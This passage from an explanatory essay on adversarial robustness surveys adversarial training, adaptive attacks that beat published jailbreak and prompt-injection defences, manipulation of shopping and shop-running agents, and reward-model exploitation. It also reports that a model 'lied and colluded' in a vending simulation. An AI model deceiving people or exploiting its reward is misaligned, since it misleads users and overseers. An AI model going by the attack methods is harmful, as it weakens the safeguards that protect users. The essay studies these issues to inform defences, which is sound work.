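In AdvGame, the attacker writes only readable text, and the resulting defender resists readable attacks far better than unreadable ones. Paulus and colleagues deliberately left out unreadable strings because other tools can screen for them. Still, the results show how much the protection depends on which attacks the training game includes.

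The training made the models less helpful to honest users, to different degrees. On a test of harmless requests written to look suspicious, the Qwen model went from answering every request to answering 94%. A Llama model given the same training went from 99% to 70%.

Wen and colleagues' method also trains two separate models. The attacker first learns from examples of 20 ways to disguise a request, and then the two models take turns training, each against a frozen version of the other. They report that the attacker learned to combine tactics in ways its examples had not shown. But the safety guarantee applies to the equilibrium, and Balcan and colleagues' result is a reason not to assume that taking turns will reach it.

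### Published defences under adaptive attack

Paulus and colleagues ran their three automated attacks with default settings. Nasr and colleagues consider this kind of test too weak. They argue that an evaluation should use *adaptive attacks*, which are designed or trained against the particular defence, and give the attacker plenty of computing power. This is the same standard as exploitability, which also assumes an opponent who knows the strategy.

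The researchers, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences. Their automated methods all work in a loop, proposing attacks, scoring them and using the best to propose more. One version trains a language model to write the attacks, while another mutates promising attacks and selects among the results. The team also held an online competition with more than 500 human participants.

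Most of the defences had originally reported success rates near zero for attackers. Under adaptive attack, most of these rates rose above 90%.

| Kind of defence | How it works | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompting** | Extra text reminds the model of its proper task | 95% or more |
| **Training on known attacks** | The model practises on a collection of past attacks | 96% to 100% |
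| **Detectors** | A separate model screens the text | 71% for one, over 90% for three |
| **Hidden checks** | The system runs a secret test for signs of manipulation | 76% for one, or 95% if the attacker knew the test |

The fourth row shows that secrecy added 19 percentage points of protection, but the defence still failed most of the time. Attackers also got past the other hidden check.

Against one of the defences trained on known attacks, attackers succeeded 2% of the time with a standard collection of prompt injections and 96% of the time when they searched for new ones. The 2% figure was accurate, but like the results of a computer poker tournament, it measured performance against opponents who never adapt.

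Human attackers did even better than the automated search. On a subset of the tests, they collectively succeeded in every case, compared with 69% for the search. This compares hundreds of people with a single program, but a deployed model also faces the combined efforts of many people.

Nasr and colleagues did not test Self-RedTeam or AdvGame, which search for new attacks during training. Nasr and colleagues say this is the only form of adversarial training that has made image recognition meaningfully robust, though only against the kinds of attack used in training. A fair test of the two methods would train a new attacker against the finished defender, as Tseng and colleagues did in Go, and let the attacker use long conversations and unreadable strings.

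### Agents that buy, sell and bargain

When a language model handles money, manipulating its decisions can cost its user money. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft, simulates a market in which some agents shop for customers and others represent restaurants or building contractors. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer gets value from an order only if it includes everything they asked for, and their gain is this value minus the price.

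When the shopping agents received a short list of the best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. But all the models strongly tended to accept the first offer, which gave speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. A business can exploit this tendency without lying. Suppose a meal is worth $20 to the customer, one restaurant offers it for $9, and another offers it for $12 but answers sooner. An agent that takes the first offer leaves the customer $3 worse off, and the faster restaurant has an incentive to raise its price further.

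Increasing the number of search results from 3 to 100 also reduced the customers' total gain, by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers also had businesses try manipulation, including fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors and prompt injection, and report vulnerabilities across models.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an experiment in which a version of Claude ran a small shop, with actual goods and customers, in the company's San Francisco office. In the first phase, the shop lost money, partly because employees talked Claude into selling things below cost. For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave the agent better tools, such as a record of what it had paid for each item. Loss-making weeks became rare, and the shop opened branches in New York and London.

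The agent became much better at serving honest customers but was still easy to fool. During a vote on a name for the shop's new AI manager, an employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole department had backed one suggestion. The agent believed this and eventually announced that a member of staff was now the chief executive. It was also ready to sign a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price until another employee pointed out that US law forbids such contracts. Anthropic had not added any special defences against manipulation, and it thinks many of these problems come from training the model to be helpful.

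Anthropic then let journalists at The Wall Street Journal try both versions of the system. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), the journalists persuaded the agent to give away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock. An automatically generated summary in the OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025) puts the project's losses at more than $1,000. Profits in the office were therefore a poor predictor of how much the agent could lose to determined opponents, especially because Anthropic's employees had begun to tire of pressing it for discounts.

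Models have since become better at running a business, at least in simulation. In *Vending-Bench 2*, a test from Andon Labs, which helped to run the shop, each model manages a simulated vending machine for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads with an average of about $15,500, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with about $11,200. The final balance doesn't measure how much money someone trying to cheat the model could take from it.

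Language models may themselves cheat. A TechCrunch post quoted in LampLighter's *AI Got Downright Ruthless When Told to Run a Vending Machine* (2026) reports that Opus 5 "lied and colluded" while achieving what was then the best result in the vending-machine simulation. A trading agent may therefore face other agents that exploit weaknesses without any human telling them to.

### Exploitable by default

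In March 2023, FAR.AI, an AI safety research group whose staff had taken part in the attacks on KataGo, published *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*. It argues that designers should expect machine learning systems to be exploitable by default. The researchers knew of no system doing anything non-trivial that had withstood an attacker with ample resources. Even Go programs, which they had expected to be unusually hard to exploit, had failed.

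They also argued that making a system more robust reduces its performance on ordinary inputs. One of the best defended image classifiers of 2022 correctly classified about 84% of ordinary photographs, a level that undefended classifiers had reached four years earlier. If this pattern holds, the most capable systems at any time will tend not to be the most robust.

FAR.AI worried most about the models that developers use to train or check other models. In a common method, a *reward model* scores a language model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the reward model makes mistakes, training will favour answers that exploit them, even if nobody intends this. Paulus and colleagues saw signs of this problem when they tried a judge that scored one reply at a time instead of comparing two. Rewards during training looked better, but the resulting model was less safe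 and less useful.

The FAR.AI researchers estimated when the problem would be solved, meaning that nobody could in practice exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. They gave a 20% chance that it would be solved before AI transforms the economy, a 45% chance that it would be solved afterwards and a 35% chance that it would never be solved. These subjective estimates are now mainly of historical interest because they predate all the work on language models described above.

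They thought an early solution was unlikely, so they recommended alignment methods that still work when some of the models involved are vulnerable. For example, developers could check a system with several tools that work in different ways, so that a single exploit is unlikely to work on all of them. They could also return the main model to an earlier version from time to time and retrain it with an improved reward model. The reward model would then only need to avoid being exploited in the same way repeatedly.

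Anthropic's shop shows why the checks need to be independent. The AI manager was supposed to stop the shop agent from being too generous, but it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic found that they shared many blind spots.

### Is it enough to make attacks expensive?

The opposing view is that a system only needs to be too difficult to exploit in practice. Ordinary software works this way. FAR.AI itself accepts that most major operating systems almost certainly contain serious flaws, but most attackers can't find one. Cryptography is a more hopeful example. The DES cipher of 1975 was broken by 1999, but its successor AES, adopted in 2001, had withstood more than two decades of study when FAR.AI wrote.

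Nasr and colleagues ignored how much computing their attacks needed, since they wanted to know whether the defences worked at all. They agree that a defence can be secure because breaking it would take more computing than anyone has, but they don't consider it secure if a cluster of ordinary processors can break it in a day. They also accept that detectors are worth having because they stop some unsophisticated attackers.

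Whether the cost of finding an attack protects a system depends on how often an attacker can reuse it. If an attack costs $C$ to find and brings in $G$ each time it works, it breaks even after $C/G$ uses. An attack that costs $20,000 to find and earns $50 per use breaks even after 400 uses, so an operator who notices it and fixes the weakness within 100 uses makes it unprofitable. Fast repair can therefore protect a system as effectively as making attacks hard to find, though less so once the attack is public, as happened in Go.

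As with the Go programs, fixing a weakness after an attack is too late if the first successful attack is a disaster. The expense of an attack may also fail to deter a government, which doesn't need to make a profit.

Whether an exploit causes a nuisance or a disaster also matters for FAR.AI's case. Its researchers give the example of a self-driving car that keeps circling the block when it sees certain stickers on road signs. An attacker can exploit this, but the worst result is a delay as long as nobody can make the car crash.

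### Limiting what an attacker can reach

A designer who can't prevent manipulation can still limit its effects. FAR.AI compares this to the rule in computer security that a program should have only the permissions it needs. Anthropic's shop agent, for example, could research products online but had no access to a payment system, so it had to ask a person before buying anything. It could also collect a customer's money before placing an order.

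Limits of this kind can restore a guarantee like the one in poker. Suppose an agent can spend at most $50 a day without a person's approval and cannot give away anything else of value. Then

$$\text{daily loss from prompt } s \;\le\; 50 \quad \text{for every possible } s.$$

A designer can work out what an attacker could make an agent do from a list of the agent's possible actions, which can be short, without listing the messages the attacker might send. For example, an email assistant that reads strangers' messages and private files can't be tricked into sending those files away if it cannot send anything.

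The guarantee fails if the list still lets the agent do something harmful. Anthropic's agent could not make payments, but it could set prices, and people persuaded it to give away its stock. The surrounding software also has to enforce the limit, because an attacker may persuade the model to ignore an instruction not to spend more than $50. A person who approves purchases can also be deceived, or can get used to clicking "yes".

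Limiting permissions is little help against a jailbreak that aims to extract dangerous information, because the harm is in the reply itself. Developers can reduce what the model knows or restrict who may use it, but both measures also affect honest users. Spending limits affect them too, since an agent that can spend only $50 without approval has to keep a customer waiting for approval of a $60 order.
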